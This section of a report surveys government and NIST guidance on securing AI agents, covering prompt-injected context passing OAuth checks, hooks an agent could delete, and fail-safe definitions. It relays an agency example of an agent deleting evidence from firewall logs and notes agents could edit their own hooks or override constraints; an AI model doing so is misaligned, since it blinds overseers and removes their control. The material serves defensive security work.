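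*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol handles permissions with OAuth, a widely used system for granting limited access to an account. A tool server can use OAuth to check whether an agent may open a customer's record. This doesn't check the rest of the agent's context, so the server could correctly authorise a request caused by a sentence injected into that context.

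### What government agencies ask for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint advice from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which CISA (2026), a US agency, announced on 1 May. The agencies call for inspecting context but don't name a hook interface. They recommend security controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, including user inputs, tool calls and model inference (running the model). A hook before each model call would be one way to follow this advice. They also recommend filters for prompt injection and tell developers to "validate context" before the agent acts.

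Several of their recommendations concern who controls the checks:

- A central service should verify the agent's identity and permissions for each request.
- The agent must not be able to override its constraints or change its own privileges.
- The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.
- The agent should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.
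- Several independent monitoring systems should compare the agent's reports with system logs.

A hook file that an agent can delete from its user's folder would fall short of this advice. One of the agencies' examples shows the danger. An employee outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access for both tasks, so it installs the patch and deletes the evidence in the logs.

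In another example, which resembles the shop's support desk, an agent handles customer tickets and looks up accounts, but it checks permissions only at start-up and reuses the result. After an attacker takes over an outside component, the agent still relies on the old decision and gives the attacker access to sensitive account functions. A check made only once per run, like LangChain's `before_agent`, would have the same weakness.

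The agencies also want systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that an agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. OpenAI's Guardrails library uses the same word for continuing when a check can't run. A vendor could therefore truthfully tell a buyer that its product is fail-safe when it does the opposite of what the agencies recommend. A better question for the buyer to ask is what the agent does when the check times out.

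The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Opening account records and paying refunds, as the shop's agent does, probably wouldn't qualify, however well hooks checked the agent's context.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues' paper is a draft that describes a possible project and invites comments, so it doesn't require anything. Most of it concerns how to identify an agent, what the agent may access, and how to connect its actions to the person it works for. Booth and colleagues come closest to inspecting context when they propose tracking where prompts and other inputs came from, as provenance labels do, so that an organisation can use this information to decide whether to allow an action. They also ask which controls help prevent prompt injection and how agents can keep tamper-proof logs, but they don't recommend a method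 for either.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NIST centre responsible, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre still has to draft a project description. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US government departments have had to use instead of "artificial intelligence" since an executive order of 29 September 2026.

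NIST's blog post is more direct about the weakness of safeguards that depend only on the model. For agents that run on an employee's own computer, NIST recommends a hardened framework or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. It objects to giving such agents the employee's own account, because the agent can then act as the employee. That access could also let an agent edit its user's hooks. Like Kaptein and colleagues, NIST warns against relying too heavily on human approval.

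More specific requirements may come from a separate NIST project that adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists planned editions for single agents and for groups of agents. The only outline available there covers predictive AI, such as a model that estimates whether a customer will repay a loan.
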